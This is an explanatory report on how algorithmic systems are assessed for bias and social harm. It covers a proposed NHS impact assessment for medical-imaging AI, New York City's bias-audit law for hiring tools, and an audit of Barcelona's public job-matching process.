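A hazard log starts with a product and records the injuries it could cause. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted developers to also consider effects on groups and on society, and to do so before they had built anything. It applied this idea to the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned NHS collection of X-rays and other scans that companies and researchers could use to train and test AI. Anyone who wanted the scans would first have to complete an impact assessment. The institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) sets out the procedure in seven steps.

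A company that wants chest scans to train software for detecting early lung cancer, for example, begins with a written exercise that should take three to five hours. Its team describes the software's purpose and the people it will affect, then considers whether it might worsen health inequalities, increase surveillance or be misused. The team describes a best case and a worst case, including what the best case would require, such as training for doctors. For each possible harm, they record who is most at risk, how important and urgent the harm is, how hard it would be to detect or put right, and what they might do about it. In the second step, members of a data access committee reject applications that are incomplete, unintelligible or plainly dangerous.

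The third step is a workshop. The NHS would recruit a paid panel of 25 to 30 patients and members of the public, chosen to represent groups that such consultations often leave out, and invite 8 to 12 of them to discuss each application. The company presents its project and answers questions. The panellists judge whether the company's best and worst cases are realistic, and add harms that it missed. Two independent experts, one in AI and one in biomedical science, help the panellists. An NHS official writes an account of the discussion, and the panellists check it.

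In an earlier draft, each applicant had to organise its own workshop. The institute changed this after interviewing developers, some of whom lacked the money and contacts to run one. One developer from a small company wondered why patients would want to talk to them. A company that ran its own workshop would also have an incentive to play down what the panel disliked.

Fourth, the company revises its assessment based on the workshop. Fifth, the full committee decides whether to release the scans. It has at least 11 members, from the sciences, law, patient groups and the NHS itself. They compare the company's document with the official's account, and if the two differ significantly, they can send the document back or refuse access. One criterion is whether an affected patient would think the company's plans for reducing harm were reasonable. Sixth, the NHS publishes the completed assessment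 with the name of someone at the company who will answer questions. Finally, the company updates it after any significant change to the software, and in any case after two years.

Unusually for a body of this kind, the committee can withhold data that the developer needs, at a point when the project is still easy to change. But its power is limited, because a company that trains its software on scans from another country never has to apply, and an NHS hospital could still buy the product.

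### What became of the assessment and the platform

The platform did not exist when the institute published its design in February 2022. The NHS AI Lab, the programme that had commissioned the work, announced in slides from that period that a trial would start that spring as part of the process for releasing existing NHS imaging data. This data included the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database. Applicants had to fill in a form and sign a contract and an access agreement to use the database, according to *National COVID-19 Chest Image Database (NCCID)*, a page by NHSX, then the NHS technology agency.

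NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, a web page last edited in February 2026, still describes the assessment as "being trialled", although it carries a notice that the whole programme is finished. The NHS does not appear to have published a completed assessment or any results, even though the procedure was designed to end in publication. Somebody may have run a workshop with patients, but if so, outsiders cannot learn from it.

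The platform also seems to have lapsed, and there is no sign that it ever opened in full. It was meant to collect scans nationally, let developers work with them securely, and provide an "app store" where hospitals could get finished AI tools. Karpathakis, Pencheon and Cushnan (2024), in *Learning From International Comparators of National Medical Imaging Initiatives for AI Development*, describe these functions and still refer to the platform as a plan. According to NHS England's *AI Deployment Platform*, the NHS AI Lab later announced a pilot of the app store alone with two regional imaging networks.

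Money may be part of the explanation. Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* reported in 2024 that the government had cut the Lab's promised funding from £250 million to £139 million. Of that, £113 million went to 83 projects under an award scheme, leaving about £26 million for everything else. The Lab's work ended in 2024, according to *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*. Computer Weekly reported that evaluators also blamed the pandemic, changes of leadership, spending reviews and government restructuring for slow progress. None of this establishes why the assessment in particular disappeared. However, the institute had warned that the committee had no basis in law and that its future would depend on NHS funding.

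### Who is harmed, and how often

A hazard log can fail to show that a tool makes errors more often for one group of patients than for others. In the allergy example, suppose that 200 of the 2,000 patients who mention an unrecorded allergy speak English as a second language. With the new controls in place, the tool omits the allergies of 11 of these patients and nine of the other 1,800. The omission rate is 5.5 per cent for the first group and 0.5 per cent for the second, but the overall rate is still 1 per cent and the score in the log is still 5.

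The 300 test recordings might not reveal this. If they matched the trust's mix of patients, only 30 would involve people who speak English as a second language, and the tool would have nearly a one in five chance of missing nothing in those 30. The trust would need a separate and much larger sample for that group. NHS England tells hospitals to confirm that the tools work for people with different accents, so a careful safety officer would look for the difference. But a log can be complete and well kept without showing which patients are harmed.

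A panel of patients might raise the problem quickly, particularly if one of them often has to repeat herself to automated phone systems. Panellists could also bring up effects that engineers rarely think of as safety hazards. For example, a man who drinks heavily may stop telling his doctor about it once he knows that software is recording him. This has a clinical consequence, so it could go into the log as a hazard, but only if somebody thinks of it. A patient on a panel might also have asked why software meant to find sick people predicted their costs instead.

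A panel of ten people can identify a concern and explain the reasons for it, but it cannot determine whether the problem affects one patient in 20 or one in 2,000, or whether a mitigation has halved it. The Ada Lovelace Institute left risk scores out of its design on the grounds that medical device regulation already covered them and that it wanted developers to consider a wider range of effects. That is reasonable as long as somebody else measures how often problems occur. Without those measurements, a committee has to make its judgement from anecdotes and vague reassurances.

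Even a panel of 30 would be hard to keep representative of patients. If 40 teams applied in a year and each had a workshop with ten panellists, each member of the panel would attend about 13 workshops. By the end of the year, the panellists would know a great deal about medical AI and be less like the patients they were supposed to represent. Recruiting new people would avoid this, but each of them would need training. The institute suggested holding workshops in quarterly batches and perhaps letting similar projects share one. It resisted letting officials choose which applications deserved a workshop, because they would tend to choose those with risks they already understood.

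The institute expected the procedure to cost more than a data protection impact assessment, mostly because of the workshops, and argued that developers of high-stakes medical AI should treat this as a normal expense. However, its design requires the NHS to pay much of the cost, and the NHS ran out of money for it.

The institute acknowledges that discussion at the workshop may not change the design, and that patients may feel powerless on a committee where they hold two of 11 seats. It would have preferred a second workshop before launch, at which panellists could say whether the system should go ahead, and a third once it was in use. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knew whether such assessments reduce harm. The missing trial was supposed to provide some of that evidence. There is a much fuller record from Amsterdam, which consulted welfare recipients about a fraud-detection model.

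A hospital could consult patients in this way without a national platform. Before testing a note-writing tool, it could pay a dozen patients for an afternoon, including some who use interpreters or have speech impairments, and ask what they would worry about. The safety officer could enter each plausible worry in the hazard log, with a test and a person responsible for it. Patients would then influence what the hospital measures, and the hospital would have to record what it did about each concern. NHS England could make this routine by adding a column to its hazard log template that lists the groups each hazard affects most.

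## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, employers in New York City that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants have had to commission a bias audit every year and publish the results by sex and race. The requirement comes from Local Law 144. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), no other jurisdiction had previously required such audits of commercial algorithms.

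The law requires much less than an impact assessment. The auditor compares how often applicants from different groups advance. The law does not require anyone to consider whether the employer needs the tool, how a rejected applicant can object, or what the employer should do about a bad result.

### What employers have to do

The law applies to hiring and promotion by employers in the city, including for remote jobs that report to a New York office. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results in the employment section of its website. It must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a web page by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law.

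The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses, and tell candidates that they can ask for a different selection process. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to opt out. The right is weak because the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires an alternative. An applicant who doesn't want software to assess her may have to apply elsewhere. Even then, as Wright and colleagues point out, she can't make an informed comparison between software and human recruiters, because no law requires employers to disclose their recruiters' biases.

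The law covers software based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, but only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the department's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

The test therefore depends on how the employer uses the tool as well as on what it does. Suppose two shops use the same software to score applicants from 0 to 100. One gives the score half the weight in its decision, and experience and an interview a quarter each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 30 per cent, and experience and the interview 35 per cent each. It needs no audit, although a low score could still keep an applicant from getting the job.

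### How the auditor calculates an impact ratio

For a tool that advances or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median, the middle score of everyone in the sample. The impact ratio then compares each group with the most successful one:

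impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest rate of any group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. The men's impact ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and the women's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

A ratio of 0.8 is the threshold of the four-fifths rule, which comes from 1978 US federal guidelines. Under this rule, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the tool had advanced 39 women, their ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold.

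The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". One reason for caution is that a single decision can change the ratio substantially when groups are small. If ten men and ten women apply, and five men and three women advance, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.6. If a fourth woman advances, the ratio rises to 0.8.

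Local Law 144 does not require tools to meet the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but different agencies enforce them.

The impact ratio is easier to calculate than most other measures of fairness because it requires only the number of applicants in each group and the number who advanced. An auditor can calculate it in the same way for a CV ranker, a recorded video interview or a personality test, and a reader can compare the results. To find out whether a tool judges men and women equally accurately, an employer would need to know how the rejected applicants would have performed, but it never sees them work. Even for the people it hires, good evidence of performance may take years to collect.

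The impact ratio does not account for how well people would do the job, so it cannot show why two groups fare differently. A ratio of 1 does not guarantee fair treatment either. If the women who apply are better qualified than the men, a tool that advances both at the same rate may be underrating the women. The US care-management algorithm selected Black patients at a higher rate than White patients, but Black patients still had to be sicker than White patients to be selected. An impact ratio is best used as a reason to investigate further, which the New York law does not require.

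### Employers decide whether the law applies to them

Five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators working with Wright and colleagues posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 per cent).

Outsiders cannot tell from these figures whether employers are breaking the law on a large scale. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. Others might have done an audit without publishing it, sent their notices by email, or posted everything on a page that the students did not find. The law has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's decision that its tool is out of scope.

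Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one the law does not cover. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but not how many violate the law.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year could cost at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit with a low impact ratio might help someone bring one. No federal body has promised to protect employers from liability for figures they publish under a local law. Employers with good results have less to fear from publishing them, so the audits that researchers can find probably show better results than the ones they can't.

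Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the results they collected were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues put the figure at 96 per cent of 386 impact ratios, from 13 distinct audit reports. This percentage does not show how many audits passed, because each report contains many ratios. The remaining 4 per cent is about 15 ratios, enough for each of the 13 reports to include a low one. A fifth of the ratios also had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups.

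Only employers are required to commission the audit, although most of them rent their tools from vendors. The city can regulate local employers but has little power over a software company based elsewhere. As a result, the employer and the auditor it hires typically have no direct access to the model or its training data.

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues set out to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The lead author works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discriminatory hiring software, but the team published its data and code so that others could check the work.

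The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. The team looked through careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites, and found 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published a report, while an industry survey found that more than 98 per cent of them used software to track applicants. Much of that software may be out of scope, so the gap is another case of null compliance.

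Of the 116 audits, 53 per cent had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure is less damning than it may seem, because an audit that reports on two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and every combination of the two contains 23 ratios, some of them for tiny groups. The team also treated each audit's breakdowns as separate sets of results, and 23 per cent of these sets included a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from a comparison of men and women alone. In 41 per cent of the sets with a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of White applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

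Anyone interpreting an impact ratio also needs to check whether being selected is good or bad for the applicant. Two of the tools, made by the company HackerRank, detect possible plagiarism and analyse images of test-takers, so an applicant would prefer not to be selected. The team left these tools out of its analysis of impact ratios.

The data was a more serious problem. Under the law, auditors should use historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed real candidates, but they may use test data if there are too few real records for a statistically significant result. Of the reports, 75 per cent used historical data and 16 per cent used test data. The team could not tell which kind the other 9 per cent used.

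Test data can be informative if it resembles the people who apply. But some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Those scores are unrelated to how the tool treats anyone, and in a large sample they will give every group about the same rate. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. Neither result is much evidence of how the tool would treat real applicants.

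Historical data can mislead too, because auditors may pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose a supermarket's tool advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.5. The auditor combines these records with those of a bank, where the tool advances 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled rates are 500 of 1,000 men and 475 of 1,000 women, so the supermarket can publish a ratio of 0.95. An employer can also rely on an audit that includes no data on its own applicants.

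Readers usually cannot tell when a report uses pooled data. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports posted by different employers, including JetBlue, Pfizer and the retailer Burlington, which all used tools from the company HireVue. Pooling could explain the matches, but the reason was not clear from the reports. One auditor, DCI Consulting Group, produced all of these duplicates.

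Tools are also hard to follow over time. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, so anyone who had not saved a copy lost the earlier results. One report disappeared before the team could verify it. Of 25 reports from 2023, the team found a 2024 successor for only 13, and some of those appeared to reuse data from the same period. In 86 per cent of audits the team could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires, and in 62 per cent it could not identify the job.

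Some companies made sweeping claims despite these gaps. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the team found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

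### Applicants whose race or sex nobody recorded

In 83 per cent of the audits, data on race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several, far more applicants lacked this data than had it. The law lets auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation if the summary states how many there were.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference the missing people could make. Suppose that *n* applicants from a group have a known identity and the tool selected *s* of them. Another *x* applicants did not give their race or sex. In the most extreme case, all of them belong to this group, which then has *n* + *x* members. If the tool selected none of the extra applicants, the group still has *s* selections. If it selected all of them, the group has *s* + *x*. The true selection rate must therefore lie in this range:

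*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

To get a range for the impact ratio, they divided both ends by the highest reported selection rate, assuming this rate did not change.

For example, suppose a tool selected 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the highest selection rate of any group was 0.5. Another 50 applicants gave no demographic details.

| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
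|---|---|---|
| The auditor leaves them out | 45 ÷ 100 = 0.45 | 0.90 |
| All belong to the group and none advanced | 45 ÷ 150 = 0.30 | 0.60 |
| All belong to the group and all advanced | 95 ÷ 150 = 0.63 | 1.27 |

If the published ratio is 0.9, the actual ratio could thus be anywhere from 0.6, a clear breach of the four-fifths rule, to about 1.27. A ratio above 1 means that this group has a higher rate than the group the auditor used for comparison. By the law's definition, its ratio would then become 1 and the other group's would fall to 0.5 ÷ 0.63, or about 0.79, which is below four-fifths.

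Across the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under this method. This is not an estimate of how many actually were, because the researchers do not expect all the missing applicants to come from one group. Small groups also heavily affect the total. Many audits had only a handful of Native Hawaiian or American Indian applicants, so a few dozen people of unknown race could change the ratio for such a group to almost any value.

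A milder assumption is that the missing applicants have the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones. Under this assumption, the share that could have been below 0.8 fell to 28 per cent. In the example, if the group made up half of the known applicants, it would account for 25 of the 50 unknown ones, and its ratio would lie between 0.72 and 1.12.

The milder assumption may also be wrong, since people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it. Gerchick and colleagues found little support for this assumption in earlier research on how employers collect such data. The two figures are best read as a test of how much the published audits can establish. Even 28 per cent is too high for a reader to take a ratio just above 0.8 at face value.

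Employers could easily narrow the range, because they know which applicants advanced even when they don't know those applicants' race. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report the selection rate of applicants with missing details. Suppose the audit in the example reported that 20 of the 50 had advanced. At worst, the group would include the 30 who did not, for a rate of 45 ÷ 130 and a ratio of 0.69. At best, it would include the 20 who did, for a rate of 65 ÷ 120 and a ratio of 1.08. The range is still wide, but calculating it doesn't require guessing which group the missing applicants belong to.

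### The median is seldom where employers draw the line

Even with complete data, the city's metric would be flawed for tools that give scores. Auditors count the people who score above the median, as though every employer advanced the top half of its applicants. But employers set their own cut-offs, which may be very high for a popular job.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women take an online test. Of the 100 people who score above the median, 52 are men and 48 are women, so the women's impact ratio is 48 ÷ 52, or 0.92. The employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 15 are men and five are women, so the women's impact ratio for interviews is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. The employer would publish the ratio calculated at the median rather than the one for interviews.

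Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores and explain what thresholds employers use. An employer that already knows its threshold could publish the ratio at that score. A more complete study would follow applicants through every stage of hiring, as researchers later did in Barcelona, because small gaps at each stage can add up to a large one.

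The law also does not require auditors to examine age, disability or pregnancy, even though discrimination on those grounds is a long-standing problem in hiring. According to earlier research that Gerchick and colleagues cite, industry lobbying helped keep these characteristics out of the law.

### How the city has enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies' audits, they found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper.

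The department had relied on complaints, but complaints seldom reached it. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75 per cent of those about hiring tools were misdirected. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. Both write for DCI, the auditing firm behind the duplicate results, so they have an interest in how the city enforces the law.

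The 32 companies were an unusually favourable sample because all of them had published audits. The department took them from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU. Its staff were checking employers that had visibly tried to comply, and they missed most of the mistakes. The department could not have found employers this way that should have published an audit but had not.

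The department's staff also did not follow their own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when they judged possible violations.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak, since the department had hardly looked for violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, closer reviews of published audits, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools where needed. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a procedure for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

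The department's refusal to look for violations matters most because applicants seldom know that software has scored them, and those who do cannot know how much weight the employer gave the score. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

The department may have become more active in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), it has more money and staff and a new research division, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their hiring tools. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that since January the department has begun proactive investigations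 and issued its first fines under Local Law 144. This claim needs better evidence, because Mills doesn't name any company that paid a fine or give any amounts.

### The federal dispute over disparate impact

A low impact ratio matters to an employer mainly because it could be evidence in a discrimination case. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and it covers disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. The threat of such a case has weakened at the federal level.

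In a disparate-impact case, workers have traditionally had to show first that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the workers can still win by identifying another practice that would meet the employer's needs with less harm, as the advocacy group NWLC (2026) explains. A low impact ratio helps workers make the initial showing but does not settle the case.

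On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) gives two main reasons: the guidelines allow liability for unequal effects regardless of the employer's likely intent, and they push employers to take race into account. The office reads Title VII as banning only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

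The opinion also makes the employer's defence easier. An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, as aptitude tests and background checks normally would. According to the Justice Department, workers would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and offer an alternative that worked equally well for the employer. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the office also concluded that the 1978 guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, were unlawful and their technical requirements for validating tests "incomprehensible".

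The concern about race-conscious decisions has some basis. Wright and colleagues, who want stronger regulation, observe that employers and developers have a strong incentive to aim for a ratio of 0.8 to avoid scrutiny. A developer can reach that figure by removing a question that has nothing to do with the job, which improves the tool. But an employer could also reach it by quietly adjusting decisions according to race, and the published ratio would look the same.

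However, this argument against treating the ratio as a target is a poor reason not to measure it. If a test rejects one group far more often than another and does not predict who will do the job well, the employer has a good reason to replace it, regardless of intent. The employer is unlikely to notice the disparity without comparing the groups.

*DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) notes that the opinion does not change Title VII and that workers can still sue. Mills reports that the attorneys general of 14 states responded in September with joint guidance that disparate impact remains enforceable under state and federal law. In June, according to the same article, a federal judge in California allowed most claims to proceed in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit alleging that Workday's screening software disadvantages applicants by race, age and disability.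 The suit is against the vendor, and the New York law places no duty on vendors.

*DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Local Law 144 still requires New York City employers to have covered tools audited. The opinion concerns liability for unequal results, which the city's law does not impose.

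If the opinion makes employers worry less about federal action, some may be more willing to publish a low ratio, but they will also have less reason to do anything about it. The audits would be of limited use to workers under the stricter standard anyway. A ratio pooled from several employers cannot show that one employer's use of a tool caused a disparity, and because auditors collect no data on job performance, the audits cannot show that an alternative would work equally well.

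The EEOC's proposal to withdraw the guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawal would remove the official source of the four-fifths rule, but auditors could keep using 0.8 as a convention. New York's auditors already do this, although the city doesn't instruct them to.

A change to federal record-keeping affects the city's law more directly. Since 1966 the EEOC has required larger private employers to report the race and sex of their workforce, and it has used the data to look for signs of discrimination. In December 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to end the requirement (Hsu 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). New York's rules define the groups in a bias audit as the categories on the federal form used for these reports. The city may now have to write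 the categories into its own rules, which would give it a chance to add age and disability.

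## A full hiring process examined in Barcelona

New York's auditors examine one tool at a time, but many other decisions also affect a job applicant. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines a whole hiring process at Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency. Employers send the agency their vacancies, and its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The final hiring figures were nearly equal for men and women, but analysts had shortlisted women less often for full-time and better-paid jobs.

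Galdón-Clavell describes the work as an impact assessment made after deployment. Its funding terms limited it to bias and fairness, so it did not evaluate privacy or governance. It is therefore closer to a very thorough bias audit than to a full impact assessment.

### Who decides at each stage

| Stage | Who decides | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An employer submits a vacancy | Employer | A set procedure for spotting discriminatory requirements |
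| 2. The agency gives the vacancy to one analyst | Agency | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords | Analyst | A record of the keywords |
| 4. The analyst runs the search, and the platform matches and ranks candidates | Analyst and software | A record of the filters; the matching rules |
| 5. The platform returns a list of profiles | Software | A record of who was left off |
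| 6. The analyst picks a shortlist | Analyst | Reasons for including or rejecting anyone |
| 7. The employer interviews and hires | Employer | Systematic information on the outcome |

The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age. Barcelona Activa's *Access to job offers* tells candidates that the agency does not handle vacancies with age or gender criteria, except in cases such as when a subsidy is tied to age. Nobody recorded which filters the analysts used, so the agency could not check whether they followed this policy.

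Galdón-Clavell had about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. An entry includes the candidate's sex, age, country of origin and education, the vacancy's sector, salary and contract type, and how far the candidate got. Galdón-Clavell compared groups on each of these, and compared the candidate pool with Spain's official labour force survey to see who was missing from the start. The figures cover only the steps that were recorded, mainly matching, shortlisting and hiring. The study lists risks in the other steps but does not measure them.

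### Similar hiring totals, unequal shortlists

Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired. Their hiring rate was about 93 per cent of men's, and the difference was not statistically significant.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
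| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The ratios for mid-salary and full-time jobs fall short of the US four-fifths rule, which has no legal force in Spain. The agency also matched women to vacancies that paid, on average, €1,147 a year less than men's. This gap appeared within 15 of the 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12, so women working in worse-paid sectors does not fully explain it. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0 per cent of the matched candidates but 14.6 per cent of those shortlisted. In most sectors, though, women's share did not change significantly between matching and shortlisting, and in healthcare it rose.

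Equal totals can hide a gap like this. In an invented example, an agency considers 1,000 men and 1,000 women and shortlists 84 of each.

| Type of job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 64 of 800 (8%) | 24 of 400 (6%) | 0.75 |
| Part-time | 20 of 200 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 1.00 |
| All jobs | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 1.00 |

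The totals match because most of the women are in the part-time group, where everyone has a better chance. An auditor who saw only the bottom row would not know that men took 64 of the 88 full-time places.

Gaps can also build up or cancel out from one stage to the next. As long as the comparison group stays the same, the impact ratio for the whole process is the product of the ratios at each stage:

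overall ratio = ratio at search × ratio at shortlisting × ratio at hiring

Three ratios of 0.9 multiply to 0.73, so a process can fall below four-fifths even when every stage is above it. A ratio of 0.75 at shortlisting followed by 1.25 at hiring gives 0.94, which looks almost equal. Something like this may have happened in Barcelona. If women had to be stronger candidates than men to reach a shortlist, employers would tend to hire a larger share of the women on it. The hiring records may also be too incomplete to show a gap, since the agency did not systematically collect outcomes from employers.

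There is experimental evidence that equality at one stage of hiring does not always carry over to the next. In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to choose one or three candidates from ranked lists of 10 or 20, and interviewed 12 professional recruiters. Giving European and non-European candidates balanced visibility in the ranking did not necessarily produce balanced shortlists. This support is not fully independent, because one of the team, Carlos Castillo, also arranged the collaboration between Galdón-Clavell and the agency.

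Galdón-Clavell overstates the contrast with New York's Local Law 144 by arguing that an audit under that law would have cleared the Barcelona system because the hiring totals were nearly equal. New York's auditors calculate how often a tool advances people, not how often employers hire them, so they would have looked at something closer to the shortlists, where the totals for men and women differed by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017. That gap was visible without dividing the data by salary or contract.

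### Age, gender identity and change over time

People aged 55 and over make up 15.6 per cent of Barcelona's active labour force, but Galdón-Clavell found none in the records and counts this as exclusion by age. Galdón-Clavell also acknowledges that someone may have removed older candidates when preparing the data, which seems the likelier explanation. Even an agency that discriminated heavily would probably have had a few older people among 497,000 entries, and this agency's analysts shortlisted candidates aged 46 to 55 more often than any younger group. The agency could settle the question by counting its registered candidates over 55.

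In the 46–55 age group, analysts shortlisted 13.3 per cent of men and 10.4 per cent of women, a ratio that Galdón-Clavell gives as 0.77. The ratios for the younger groups were 0.94, 0.87 and 0.93, in order of age, so the gap was widest among the oldest candidates but did not grow steadily with age.

The result for non-binary candidates is more striking but much less certain. Analysts shortlisted 3.51 per cent of them, compared with 11.89 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.295. But there were only 285 entries for this group, and ten led to a shortlist. At the men's rate, about 34 would have. Galdón-Clavell calls the finding indicative and adds that the agency forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers. That means little, because the agency forwarded only about 0.5 per cent of Spanish candidates, and at that rate it would have forwarded one or two of the 285.

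Between 2017 and 2022, the gap in shortlisting rates between men and women narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points to less than 1.3. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18 per cent to about 9 per cent, perhaps because more people were competing for each vacancy. A gap in percentage points tends to halve when the overall rate halves, but this one shrank by much more. If the overall rate was midway between the men's and women's rates, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. Galdón-Clavell found no record of a deliberate change that would explain the narrowing. The ratios for mid-salary and full-time jobs pool all five years, so they may not describe the agency in 2022.

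### Weaknesses in the data

Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. It reports that 24 per cent of records lack the candidate's gender, which would leave about 378,000 entries with a recorded gender. But it also reports more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, at least 480,000 in total. The 24 per cent may refer to people instead of entries, but the study does not explain this. It also gives a discard rate of about 36 per cent for both men and women, but the highest rate it gives for any age group is about 13 per cent. The published figures therefore need checking against the records before anyone relies on the smaller differences.

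The data contains nothing on skills or work experience, so nobody can tell whether the men and women were equally qualified. It does include education, which may explain part of the gap. Analysts shortlisted candidates with higher qualifications 40 to 42 per cent less often than high-school graduates, possibly because many vacancies were for junior jobs. Women were 58 to 62 per cent of the candidates in several of the higher qualification categories and 37 per cent of those with a secondary certificate. The study doesn't compare men and women with the same education, which would have tested this explanation.

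Candidates' preferences may also help explain the full-time gap. Galdón-Clavell rules this out because analysts, not candidates, match people to vacancies. However, Barcelona Activa tells candidates that they can turn down an offer, which removes them from that selection, and that they can apply directly to vacancies on its website. One of its notices from the study period, *Direcció àrea RRPP, Protocol i Hospitality* (2022), included a TalentClue link for applying. If women declined full-time jobs more often, perhaps because they were caring for children, the records could show a lower shortlisting rate for them even if analysts treated men and women alike. There would still be reason to ask employers about their hours.

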